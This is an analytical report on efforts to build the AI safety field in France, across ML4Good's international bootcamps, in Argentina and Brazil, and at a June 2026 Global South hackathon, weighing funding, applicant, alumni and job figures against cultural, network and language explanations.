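The study groups also failed, even though most of their members had been through a camp and were presumably interested. EffiSciences put them in groups of five to work on AI safety projects, hoping that they would hold each other to account and need little mentoring. The remote groups struggled to schedule meetings and then stopped meeting. Some members ran out of time or motivation, and they didn't ask for help, although they could have. The organisers advised anyone trying this again to set weekly work and provide a mentor at least every three weeks. Meanwhile, a weekly gathering in person at ENS, with a talk, a discussion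 and time to work together, grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a lack of supervision and company was a bigger problem for the students than a lack of interest.

Many of the Turing Seminar's top students looked for internships in France but could not find any in AI safety. Master's students often settle on a speciality during an internship, and those whom the seminar had convinced would have to intern in another subject or leave the country. Places on foreign programmes were also scarce, and Dana and colleagues described the existing routes as "clogged". By mid-2023 EffiSciences had taken on one research intern. It hoped to offer more internships and was looking into a research laboratory in Paris.

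This is good evidence for a shortage of mentors and jobs, but much weaker evidence for a shortage of courses, since EffiSciences created courses quickly and students came. Many able students had not considered the field, and the camps seem to have worked partly by changing what they thought was possible. Dana and colleagues found that "kickstarting" participants, by showing them that they could do meaningful work within two years, mattered at least as much as teaching them technical skills.

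Contacts abroad could get around the shortage at home. Alexandre Variengien, who became CeSIA's head of research, had worked at Redwood Research in Berkeley and written a master's thesis at Conjecture in London. This is a single case, and it fits the network explanation as well as the supply-side one. It also shows how a country can gain mentors when people train abroad and return.

### AI ethics, French and English

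There were few internships because students need a laboratory to host them, and few French laboratories worked on AI safety. Culture may partly explain this, since academic norms influence what professors choose to study. Dana and colleagues observed that AI ethics already had academic approval in France, so professors could easily teach it and get support for their research. Someone who wanted to work on AI safety might have to choose between the subject and an academic career.

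French universities do research on the harms of AI, mostly under headings other than AI safety. ENS-PSL's *AI and Society Institute* describes an institute that it runs jointly with Université Paris Dauphine. The heads of both institutions sit on the steering committee. The institute's four research areas are social justice, the future of work, robustness and security, and language and disinformation. Robustness and security overlaps with AI safety, and a professor there could supervise a thesis that an AI safety researcher would recognise as work in the field.

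I don't think French academic culture was hostile to the subject, or the Turing Seminar would not have happened. EffiSciences had accredited courses at elite institutions within about eighteen months of its founding, and it advised groups elsewhere that it could be worth sending a university a couple of emails. But letting outsiders teach a seminar is a much smaller commitment for a university than creating a research post or persuading an established professor to change direction, and the early results contain no sign of either of those. In its 2024 funding request, CeSIA also reported early signs in France of the division between AI ethics and AI safety, and it was inviting people from both fields to the same panels.

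The organisers did adapt their pitch. CeSIA generally shows audiences failures that researchers have already demonstrated in AI systems. It avoids theoretical claims such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This fits some European organisers' impression that French audiences distrust certain abstract arguments, although concrete examples probably work better everywhere. If culture was an obstacle, changing the examples partly removed it.

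Public opinion does not seem to be a major obstacle either. In an OpinionWay poll that CeSIA commissioned, 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it (*Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 2026). Asked what should guide AI, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, so it had an interest in the result. People can also want AI to slow down without wanting a career studying neural networks.

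The French programmes have used both French and English. EffiSciences wrote its early call for applicants in French but printed the curriculum in English, explaining that most of the material would be in English. For the summer 2023 camp, it wrote the call in English too, because it now wanted international applicants. ML4Good scheduled three camps in France for September and October 2026, all taught in English. The one-day seminars and the online recordings of the Turing Seminar are in French.

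The students at these early events came largely from very selective universities, where reading papers in English is routine, so their experience is weak evidence about students elsewhere in France. The subject does have a large audience in French. CeSIA worked with nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month, though watching a video is a much smaller step than applying to a programme. The switch to English has also made the camps a poorer measure of French participation, because a camp held in Normandy can now fill with participants from Germany and Italy.

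### CeSIA from 2024 to 2026

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences in March or May 2024 (its own accounts differ). Its funding request that year set out a twelve-month budget of $338,000. Salaries for the equivalent of six full-time posts made up $212,000 of this, or about $35,000 a post. By comparison, a MATS fellow's living stipend would come to $60,000 over a full year. CeSIA's budget also included $50,000 for research grants and internships, which the seminar students had lacked. CeSIA had already raised $150,000.

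In the same request, the organisers said they had reached more than 1,000 students in two years and steered more than 30 people towards AI safety careers. The student figure was up from 700 the year before, but Dana and colleagues had already put the number of careers at 30. The organisers may not have done a new count. If the figure was current, few of the second year's students had moved towards AI safety careers, as one would expect with a shortage of internships.

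Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked on the funding page whether an organisation as small as CeSIA should do advocacy, research and field-building at once. Berthet replied that the three supported each other and that CeSIA had more than 15 dedicated volunteers, some of whom had joined through its teaching.

Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers. It listed five main funders, none of them French: Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme had paid for some of the ML4Good camps, which were about to move to their own organisation.

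CeSIA has not grown much since. *CV Segerie 2026*, the CV of its executive director (Segerie, 2026), puts the team at seven. In May 2026, CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* advertised three more jobs, based in Paris or remote within the EU or Britain, none of which required French.

Most of CeSIA's work is now on policy. The team divides its time between French AI governance, the EU's AI Act and an international campaign for "red lines", limits on AI that governments would agree never to cross. More than 200 people have signed its call for these, including 12 Nobel laureates. CeSIA's newsletter introductions reflect the change. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* listed training first among its activities, while the later *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* described CeSIA as an independent think tank and centre of expertise. CeSIA's size is therefore a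 poor measure of how many French students are entering the field.

Segerie still leads the Turing Seminar at ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS in Paris. More than 1,000 students worldwide have used the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook that grew out of the course.

Segerie writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. He lists their employers as the EU AI Office, Mistral, MATS, the GPAI Policy Lab, Seldon Lab and LawZero, a research organisation led by Yoshua Bengio. The total includes graduates of camps in many countries and is not broken down by nationality or residence, so the number of French people is unknown. Mistral is based in Paris, but jobs at the EU AI Office in Brussels or at LawZero in Montreal do not add to the number of people working in France.

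The clearest evidence of new paid posts in France is CeSIA's own team of seven. Research funding was still on CeSIA's agenda in May 2026, when it and the Paris Peace Forum sent a questionnaire to public and philanthropic research funders as part of their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*.

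## The ML4Good bootcamp in other countries

After its first camps in France, ML4Good took its free bootcamp to Switzerland and Germany in 2023, and later to Britain, Brazil, Colombia, Singapore, Canada and South Africa. Because the course is nearly the same in each country, the camps serve as a rough repeated trial. If the course attracts many local people in one country and few in another, the difference should come from the countries themselves or from how much effort went into advertising it.

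Most dates in this table come from calls for applications, so the table could include a camp that organisers later cancelled. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, a list of programmes that have used CeSIA's textbook, confirms that the first camps in Britain, South America, Asia and Canada took place.

| Date | Place | Local partner or grant recipient | Known participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Switzerland | | |
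| 24 August to 3 September 2023 | Germany | Effective Altruism Germany | From 6 countries |
| 28 March to 7 April 2024 | Britain | Dandelion Labs | |
| 18 to 28 July 2024 | Brazil | Condor Initiative | |
| 31 August to 10 September 2024 | Britain (Blackpool) | Dandelion Labs | From all over Europe |
| 23 September to 3 October 2024 | Germany | Effective Altruism Germany | 25, mostly from Europe |
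| 11 to 21 April 2025 | Colombia | AI Safety Colombia | |
| 16 to 26 May 2025 | Western Europe | | |
| 6 to 16 June 2025 | Central Europe | | |
| 17 to 27 July 2025 | France (governance) | | |
| 20 to 28 September 2025 | Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Hub | 14 |
| 2025 | Canada | | |
| April 2026 | Western Europe; South Africa | AI Safety South Africa | |
| May 2026 | Central Europe; Lyon (governance) | | |
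| June 2026 | Canada | | |
| September and October 2026 | Britain; France (three camps) | | |

ML4Good also ran a camp with Erasmus+ money, apparently in mid-2024. Its *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* lists Italy among the host countries. *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025), an ML4Good job notice, reports 15 camps and more than 300 alumni by August 2025. Earlier that year the organisers had expected to run 12 camps in 2025, but the notice put the number at nine. Weak demand in some places could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of staff, since ML4Good had only two full-time employees.

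The course has changed over time. For the 2023 German camp, ML4Good kept close to the French format, with seven days of deep learning and three on AI safety research. The 2026 camps last eight days and have separate technical and governance tracks. According to ML4Good's *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, organisers planned to replace about 40% of the technical curriculum for the first governance camp. Comparing Colombia in 2025 with South Africa in 2026 therefore means comparing somewhat different courses as well as different countries.

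### How organisers choose the sites

In 2024 ML4Good advertised for organisations and individuals to help it expand, including into regions with few opportunities in AI safety. It had not yet decided which locations to prioritise. A partner would help find a venue, advertise within the country and send someone to the camp. An individual organiser would need about 150 hours over four months. People could also use a form on the website to ask for a camp in their own country, as ML4Good had suggested in its first British call. In August 2025 ML4Good still listed the choice of regions among the questions it wanted its next director to answer.

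ML4Good camps tend to go to places where someone already wants one. The Condor Initiative, ML4Good's Brazilian partner, ran its own AI safety camps for university students. Before ML4Good arrived in South Africa in April 2026, AI Safety South Africa had run its introductory courses there, and Condor Camp had brought together 24 participants in November 2024, some of whom went on to start groups at two universities.

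This biases the trial in favour of the supply-side explanation. The cultural explanation predicts that bootcamps will fail where hardly anyone cares about the subject, but nobody volunteers to host one in those places. The table therefore omits the countries where a bootcamp would be most likely to attract no participants.

The camps also affect each other. According to ML4Good, participants in the Brazilian camp started or revived four local groups, including one in Colombia. Nine months later, ML4Good ran its Colombian camp in partnership with AI Safety Colombia. Carreras con Impacto, a careers programme for Latin American students, reported that Fernando Avalos, a co-founder of the Colombian initiative, had won a place at ML4Good. The Colombian camp is therefore evidence that one camp can produce the organisers of the next, which a funder would hope for if local organisers were scarce.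 It is weaker evidence that Latin Americans will attend, because it is not an independent second test.

### Money and costs

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the expansion, at first through local organisations. It gave €37,098 for the 2023 German camp (*Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp*) and €53,000 for the next one (*Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*). It also gave Dandelion Labs £82,300 for two British camps. After ML4Good became a separate organisation, it received £114,504 in January 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *ML4Good*, 2025). A later grant, listed on the website of the foundation Good Ventures, was for £709,496 over two years.

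These five grants total about $1.3 million, and the last accounts for almost three quarters of that. That grant came after the format had reached Brazil, so the early spread needed only modest sums and a lot of local labour.

In 2025 a camp cost about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants, compared with roughly €900 per participant at the first French camps. Staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue, which cost less in Brazil and Colombia than in Britain. The organisers had no complaint about the availability of funds, but one of their main problems was finding the right people to apply.

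### What the application numbers can and cannot tell

ML4Good typically received 130 to 150 applications per round in 2025, depending on the region. It interviewed about 40 people and admitted about 20, or around seven applicants per place. That is well below the 18 at MATS, though MATS pays its fellows and lasts much longer.

If every region really produced between 130 and 150 applications, uptake would be surprisingly even. That would count against a strong version of the cultural explanation, under which at least some regions should have produced far fewer. But the range is an organiser's rough description of a typical round, and it predates the Singapore camp, so it has no bearing on claims about culture in East Asia. Organisers can also even out the numbers by advertising for longer where applications arrive slowly. In 2024 ML4Good extended the deadline for a camp in Britain, though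 possibly for another reason.

A comparison between countries would need the number of applications from each, adjusted for factors such as the number of computer science students and the amount of advertising. If the rates were similar in countries such as Poland, Colombia and Singapore, culture would be unlikely to be the main obstacle. The network explanation would still be possible, because each country may have a few hundred people who follow English-language AI safety forums, and the camps may be drawing only on them. Very different rates would be harder to interpret, because a low rate in one country could reflect local attitudes, an overworked partner, expensive flights or a camp held during exams.

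ML4Good has not published such figures, and its regions are too large to stand in for countries. In *ML4Good West & Central Europe*, the organiser carolinaollive (2025) invited people from 19 countries to the western 2025 camp and from 21 to the central one, so a full western camp could have had ten French participants or none. Germany was on neither list, but ML4Good told a reader who asked that Germans could come to the western camp and that there would probably be a separate German one later in the year.

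The rule that applicants should choose the camp for their own region helps show which region participants came from, though not which country. ML4Good accepted only people based in Latin America for its Colombia camp, so visiting Europeans could not fill it, as they could a camp in Germany or Britain. The 2024 German camp had 25 participants, mostly from across Europe, according to *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* (2024), and *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* describes a similar mix in Blackpool that September.

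The Singapore camp was smaller than usual. Its 14 participants came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan, according to one participant's account, *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* (2025). The camp's size is not reliable evidence of weaker interest in Asia, because without the number of applicants we can't tell whether few people applied, the organisers were strict, or some of those admitted could not travel. Fourteen people from seven places are also too few to draw conclusions about interest in Japan or China separately.

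The language explanation also remains untested, because ML4Good teaches all the camps in English, including those in Latin America. On the application form for the Colombian camp, ML4Good told applicants not to worry about grammatical errors. This may have encouraged some hesitant writers, but participants still had to work in English for ten days. An informative next step would be to run a Spanish-language camp in Colombia with the same partner and the same number of places.

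### Reaching people outside existing circles

The organisers describe marketing as a major difficulty that grew with the number of camps. They want motivated people who have no connection to the existing AI safety community, but they do not know where to find them or how to word the message. This is surprising, given that there were seven applicants per place. The most likely explanation is that many applicants come from the same circles or lack the commitment ML4Good is looking for.

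Participants' accounts fit this. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian professional living in Germany who had read the 80,000 Hours book and found the camp on that organisation's job board. The participant who wrote about the Blackpool camp, held at a hotel run for people in the effective altruism movement, had followed AI safety as a hobby for about two years and had taken a BlueDot course. These are only two people, and people who write reports on community forums are more likely than others to have already been reading those forums.

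ML4Good's recent admissions policy may strengthen the pattern. For the summer and autumn 2026 camps, ML4Good (2026) asked for people who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as finishing a course, attending a local group's events or reading widely. Earlier in the year, it had told Effective Altruism Forum readers that referring strong candidates was among the most useful things they could do. Both are sensible ways to fill 20 places with people likely to stay in the field. However, they also make a student who lives in a city with no group and has never met anyone in the field less likely to hear of the camp and less likely to get in.

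This evidence favours the network explanation over the idea that a shortage of places is the whole problem. Money and a venue made the camps possible, but local partners had to find the participants, and they presumably began with people they could reach. ML4Good could test this with data it already has, because its application form asks where people live and how they found out about the programme. Contacts would look more important if most applicants in new countries came through friends and effective altruism groups, and few through university advertising. If ordinary advertising worked about as well in Bogotá as in Paris, the shortage of places would be the better explanation.

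### What alumni did next

Nearly everything published about ML4Good's alumni, including the 2026 impact assessment, comes from ML4Good itself. In early 2025 it listed employers of alumni including the European AI Office, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking organisation that studies global catastrophic risks. Other alumni had interned at research groups such as Redwood Research or gone on to fellowships such as MATS. In 2026 ML4Good added Britain's AI Safety Institute. The lists don't show how many people went to each place or which camp they attended, so most of the names could come from ten of the 300 alumni or from a hundred.

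CeSIA's *Impact* says ML4Good reaches 250 students a year, but nine camps of 20 people would reach only 180. The original plan for twelve camps in 2025 would have reached 240, so the figure may come from that plan.

Participants most often describe moving on to more training. Many of those at the 2024 German camp later applied to programmes such as MATS, and the Lyon participant was applying to Talos. The Singapore participant came away believing that it was possible to start without an advanced degree, much like the "kickstarting" effect organisers noticed in France. Camps seem able to give people this confidence in several countries, but whether participants then find a supervisor or a salary depends on what else is available.

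Condor's camp in South Africa, a separate programme with a similar purpose, provides some direct evidence on this. It asked participants before and after the week what stood in the way of their entering the field. The number worried about lacking knowledge fell from 15 to 8, and the number worried about networks fell only slightly, from 11 to 9, but the number worried about funding doubled from 5 to 10. The group is tiny, but the result is plausible, because people who learn what a career in AI safety involves also learn how few paid positions there are. A third of the participants applied for entry-level positions afterwards, and about two people reached the later stages.

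### A cheaper course in Germany

Alongside the ML4Good camps in Germany, AI Safety Collab Germany ran a part-time introductory course, mostly in online discussion groups, with two to three hours of reading and preparation a week. It published these results for two cohorts, one beginning a few months after the first German bootcamp and the other shortly before the second.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
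|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Survey responses | About 18 | About 8 |
| Would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety | About 50% | About 25% |
| Planned or considered a career in the field | About 25% | About 25% |

Introductory places were easy to get in Germany. The organisers accepted at least 95% of applicants in both rounds, and in the first round 55 people never turned up. Applying to a free online course therefore seems to be weak evidence of commitment. Applying to ML4Good is stronger evidence, because the form takes 30 to 45 minutes and applicants know they will have to give up more than a week, but some of those 130 to 150 people would probably have dropped out too.

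The reported effects are based on very few survey responses. In the summer cohort, 25% of about eight respondents is two people. Participants who enjoyed the course were also more likely to fill in the survey, so the results don't show that a quarter of all 60 participants were heading for careers in AI safety.

The course took roughly nine to ten hours of organisers' time for each person who finished, and a bootcamp takes considerably more. ML4Good estimates that an organiser works about 150 hours and a teaching assistant about 105. If the head teacher works as long as an assistant, a camp with one organiser, one teacher and two assistants takes about 465 hours of staff time, or 23 hours for each of 20 participants. Food and accommodation are an additional expense.

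Participants probably commit more to the bootcamp than to the German course. At the Blackpool bootcamp, nearly everyone attended every session, while weekly attendance on the German course fell to about 40%. But ML4Good admits about one in seven applicants and the German course accepted almost everyone, so ML4Good's alumni would be more likely to enter the field even if neither programme had any effect.

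The organisers of the German course had a recruitment problem much like ML4Good's. They recommended advertising beyond effective altruism networks, for example to students of computer science and political science. Applications rose to 372 in spring 2025, but by then the figures covered an international programme. Thirty-two participants came from London and 12 from Berlin, so the increase is not evidence that interest in Germany had grown.

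## Argentina and Brazil: volunteer groups, camps and a funded scholarship

Open Philanthropy gave more than twelve times as much to a Brazilian student camp as to an Argentine research scholarship. The camp has since closed. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian researcher, describes Argentina's Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) as probably the largest and most established AI safety community in the region.

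### Buenos Aires before the main grant

Eitan Sprejer, a physics graduate, and Luca De Leo founded BAISH in 2024 around the University of Buenos Aires. De Leo had followed AI safety since 2016. According to BAISH's *Our Team*, he received grants from two foreign funders to train for AI safety research, probably before BAISH existed.

The university already had a professor willing to teach the subject. *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024) outlines a mostly theoretical course. Its topics include the orthogonality thesis, deceptive alignment (a system that behaves well only until it can safely stop doing so) and how to build a system that will let people switch it off.

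The main grant came in March 2025, when Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for AISAR, a six-month scholarship at the university's Institute of Computer Science. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina — Research Scholarships* names the organisers as Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, who planned to pair students with established researchers at the university. BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a stipend of $600 a month for 20 hours a week, plus a computing budget. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, so their stipends came to $21,600, about 28% of the grant.

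The volunteers therefore organised before the main grant arrived, as volunteers in France had. But BAISH began more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the worldwide rise in interest in AI could explain why the group formed, though it could not explain the first French camp. The founders and organisers also had unusual contacts. Arcuschin, who has a doctorate from the University of Buenos Aires, had taken part in MATS. Someone without that background might not have known that Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals, or how to write one.

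Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course* was another sign of interest in the city, besides BAISH. It advertised a free eight-week programme starting on 31 March 2025, with online and in-person options. The course began in the same month as the AISAR grant, so it is unlikely to have resulted from the grant.

### What the first scholars produced

AISAR's organisers have reported how many scholars they took but apparently not how many people applied, so its ratio of applicants to places cannot be compared with ML4Good's seven or MATS's 18. Even a high ratio would not clearly have shown interest in AI safety, because paid research places at the university are competitive in other subjects too. FCEN-UBA's *Dictamen becas lambda 2da edicion* (2025), from the faculty of exact and natural sciences, describes how a committee awarded ten general scholarships, ranking students first by their teaching experience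 and then by their grades.

The scholars' output is almost as hard to establish. BAISH lists seven works by people connected with the group between June and November 2025: three papers, a master's thesis and three hackathon projects, two of which won prizes. The list does not separate AISAR's results from the rest, and the earliest project is from June, before the scholarship's first round. Six of the seven works have Sprejer or De Leo as an author, so the list is better evidence of the two founders' activity than of many new people entering research.

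Sprejer was also one of the first AISAR scholars and describes a project on "persona vectors", which are patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can use them to monitor or change the model's personality. Sprejer's collaborator on the project was a fellow at Anthropic, so at least one scholar got some expertise from abroad. Sprejer would very likely have worked on AI safety without the scholarship, though perhaps for fewer hours a week.

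Some of the group's research is substantial. One study tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that alters a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal representations. The tool did change the behaviour, but it also reduced accuracy on 171 multiple-choice questions, from 66% to 46% for a small Llama model and from 87% to 73% for a larger one. Students in Buenos Aires can evidently do technical work that researchers elsewhere would recognise, which supports the LATAM Research Fellowship's hypothesis that the region has untapped talent.

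### From the chat group to a job

In mid-2026 BAISH reported the following numbers in a request for funding.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp community | Over 250 |
| Monthly social events | 50 to 80, about half of them newcomers |
| Courses since 2024 | Over 80 |
| AISAR scholarship | 6 in the first round, 15 planned for the second |
| Fellowships and training elsewhere | 20 |
| Full-time AI safety roles | At least 5 |

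The chat group has grown, but membership is a weak measure of participation. Sprejer reported more than 150 members around the end of 2025, about 30 of them active. A few months later BAISH listed two chat groups, one with more than 190 members and one with more than 140, so part of the apparent growth to 250 may depend on which group the organisers counted.

BAISH puts the population of Buenos Aires at 16 million, so 250 members is about one person in 64,000, too few to reveal much about attitudes in the city. The monthly events are better evidence of wider interest, because each draws 25 to 40 new people. Most of them do not seem to stay, or the chat group would have grown much faster.

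Technical events draw fewer people than social events. In November 2025 AISAR held an online seminar with Nora Ammann, who works on a $70 million research programme on provably safe AI at a British government agency. *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025) announced it to a university mailing list, and 15 people attended (AISAR, *Nora Ammann*). The format may explain part of the gap, since a Zoom talk on a weekday morning is less appealing than a social event, but the gap also suggests that many of the people at the socials are curious rather than ready to do research.

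The 20 people in outside programmes took at least 25 places, so some attended more than one programme. Eight of the places were at ML4Good, four at MARS and four at SPAR, a part-time programme in which mentors supervise research remotely. The total of 20 does not distinguish between a short ML4Good camp and a months-long fellowship, which are very different achievements.

BAISH says it was "instrumental" in placing the five people, who include its own directors, in full-time roles. It names EquiStamp, Apart Research and 80,000 Hours as three of the employers. All three are foreign, though some of their staff work remotely and may still live in Buenos Aires. The request also lists ten posts held by people connected with the group, without separating members from advisers. Only one of these, a professorship at the University of Buenos Aires, is at an Argentine institution.

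These placements bring more Argentines into the field but add very few jobs in Argentina. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* found no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical AI safety, and concluded that the local programmes mostly send people out of the region. It names five Latin Americans who work at institutions in the United States and Europe. Remote work makes the loss smaller than it would have been a decade ago, because someone employed by Apart can still teach a course in Buenos Aires.

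### Money that could not pay salaries

BAISH's organisers reported having 16 volunteers in mid-2026, each with limited hours. Their funders' terms allowed them to pay for running costs but not salaries. They had used donations from the directors to hire a part-time operations lead and some community managers.

BAISH asked for $27,000 to pay for one and a half full-time posts for six months. The full-time rate was $3,000 a month, about what CeSIA had budgeted for a post in Paris. With $45,000, BAISH could also pay someone to lead work on AI governance. The request lists a $27,000 grant from grantmaking.ai and three smaller grants totalling $33,500. The grantmaking.ai grant equals the amount requested for salaries, so BAISH may already have found the money.

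The shortage was much narrower than a general lack of funding in Latin America. Places on introductory courses were available, and BlueDot Impact had paid for eight rounds of them, but BAISH couldn't pay for an organiser's working week. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, by an organiser of the June 2026 hackathon who wants to copy BAISH in Colombia, also concludes that the limit was organisers' time, and says that money was not. The two accounts are compatible, since a weekend event costs little when the organisers work unpaid. A salary doesn't guarantee a good organiser, either. BAISH thought its plan would most likely fail for lack of the right person, and it had only one candidate in mind.

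Contacts also matter, even when places are available. BarilocheOpina's *Ricardo Prieto* (2026) is an interview with an AI specialist from Bariloche, in Patagonia, who was the only Latin American among about 20 people from around the world on a week-long AI safety course in London. Prieto heard about the course through a professor from his master's degree, who sent a message on a Sunday night. Applications closed at nine the next morning.

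### The Condor Camps

Funding in Brazil was larger and came earlier. The Condor Camps took university students away for about a week to discuss existential risks, and later concentrated on AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $301,197 in June 2023, and its *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records another $652,465. The two grants total about $954,000, more than the "roughly $800,000" that *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* estimates for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in the whole region.

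The organisers ran three camps for Brazilians. The third took place in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February, apparently in 2024, and had 17 places for Brazilians. Seven of those went to students at one school, the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV) school of applied mathematics in Rio de Janeiro, according to FGV's *Condor Camp*. Two earlier participants, also from FGV, returned as a mentor and a facilitator. The camps evidently found keen students in Brazil, but may have done so by word of mouth within a few departments.

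Condor Camp surveyed the second cohort after twelve months and the third after six, and 70% replied. Of those who replied, 23% had done some AI safety research and 25% were building local communities, but only 4% held positions in the field. If the second camp was about as large as the third, 4% is one person. The examples of a "position" include a SPAR fellowship, which is part-time training. In the latest cohort, 82% thought they would probably not have achieved similar results without the camp. This judgement has the same weakness as the alumni surveys at MATS.

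Two outcomes are easier to trace than these percentages. Two alumni wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it in FGV's undergraduate AI degree. José Pedro Faustino, a student at the University of São Paulo, first heard of AI safety at a Condor Camp. According to *Contributors*, Faustino then won a grant to study deep learning and created a course for other alumni. Faustino later wrote a paper with Sprejer and Fernando Avalos, the Colombian organiser who had attended ML4Good. The paper combined the ratings of several AI judges to predict human preferences. Its authors came from three Latin American countries, but they came to work together through Apart Research, a foreign organisation.

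Condor has since closed, as has a fellowship at a university in Mexico City, for reasons that are not public. Condor's closure is hard to square with a simple supply-side explanation, because nearly a million dollars paid for participation but left no lasting institution. BAISH did more with less money, possibly because it met weekly near a university where its members already studied. A camp needs flights and hotels each time, and its participants then go home to different cities. However, a comparison made in 2026 favours BAISH because it is still running, and some of Condor's alumni may be working in the field uncounted.

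### The survey of barriers in South Africa

Condor's South African camp cost $61,004, or about $2,540 for each of 24 participants. Between the surveys before and after the week, the number of people unsure about their career path fell from 11 to 8, and worries about funding doubled. The increased worry fits BAISH's experience that pay was scarcer than places on courses.

However, the survey is poor evidence about Brazil or Argentina. South African universities teach largely in English, so few participants would have named language as a barrier. Students at a camp in Recife or Córdoba might have answered differently. The published percentages also imply 25 respondents, one more than the number of participants, so a change of two or three people means little.

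### Culture and language in Latin America

Evidence from both countries counts against the strong version of the cultural explanation. Students came, some did research, and a public university professor designed a course around the abstract theory that CeSIA avoids with French audiences. Argentina does have sceptics. Menghini (2026) reported in *No hay evidencia* that Alexander Ditzend, the president of Argentina's Society of Artificial Intelligence, sees no evidence that the technology endangers humanity. Many American researchers share his view, so it can't explain why Argentina has fewer AI safety researchers than California.

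Culture seems to have more influence on which problems people choose. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes a regional debate about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology, in which some critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. FGV's *AI Safety from the Global Majority* advertised an event in Rio to "challenge Western-centric assumptions" about the subject. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of English and Portuguese prompts that try to make models produce harmful content about minority groups, and found that how often a model refuses can change sharply with the group under attack. A count limited to catastrophic risk might leave these researchers out, though their methods are standard in AI safety.

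The Brazilian researcher argues that universities are wary of AI safety because it depends on American philanthropists, and they don't want to appear to serve someone else's agenda. If so, another large grant from Coefficient Giving could fill more places but also make Brazilian universities less willing to create permanent posts. Grants from the national science councils could avoid this problem, but none of the councils has a funding line for AI safety.

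The language explanation remains untested in both countries. BAISH asks applicants to its main course for "a good level of English", and although Abriola's syllabus is in Spanish, all ten works on its reading list are in English. Students who read English badly would have had little reason to apply, so they do not appear in any of the figures. One BAISH member wrote a master's thesis in Spanish on AI debate, so a student can at least present research in the local language.

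Better evidence may come from iaS, a Madrid-based organisation that lists BAISH in its network and has scheduled an online course on AGI strategy for January 2027. Its *Seguridad de la IA en español* starts from the complaint that 650 million people speak Spanish while the debate takes place in English. If the course attracts many Latin Americans who never applied to an English-language programme, language was keeping them out.

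## One hackathon in seventeen cities, June 2026

From 19 to 21 June 2026, the non-profit Apart Research held a Global South AI Safety Hackathon with hubs in 17 cities in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, AI security, AI governance or "responsible AI". They submitted 216 reports, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026), written by that hub's main organiser. Apart covered the prizes, judging and online platform, while local organisers found venues and participants.

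That is a large number of entries for Apart. Its next big event, a September sprint on AI incidents run with CeSIA, drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries (Schipper, 2026, *Eight reports, one bar*). The June event drew nearly as many entries, though it targeted only three regions.

### How alike the hubs were

The hackathon comes closer to a controlled comparison than any one country's programme. In June 2026 all the teams worked on the same weekend, used the same report format, competed for prizes of $1,000, and could watch the same online talks. The month's AI news was also the same for everyone, so a difference between two hubs is unlikely to come from timing. ML4Good, by contrast, ran its camps over three years and changed the course along the way.

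The hubs differed in other ways. In New Delhi, Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) listed 20 June as the only in-person date, whereas the Bogotá organisers rented a house for three nights. AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* notice narrowed the Johannesburg event's scope to policy and evaluations for Africa. Organisers in Da Nang, Vietnam, promised computing credits in their *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* notice, but Bogotá's participants had none and paid for their own computing.

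Different cities may also have had different judges. Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* told Bengaluru participants that judges would come from institutions in their region. Gelves also recruited judges, almost all Colombian or living in Colombia. If they scored mainly Colombian entries, a generous panel could have raised every Colombian project in the overall ranking.

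Apart picked some cities where AI safety groups were already active. AI Safety Colombia, the community of students and professionals behind the Bogotá hub, had already hosted an ML4Good camp, and AI Safety South Africa had run several programmes before it opened hubs in Cape Town and Johannesburg. Other hubs were organised quickly. Ethereum Hub's *AI Safety & Cybersecurity*, an early announcement of the event, mentioned 8 hubs, fewer than half the final number. Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, began work six weeks before the event. Volunteers evidently came forward once Apart offered them a format and a little money.

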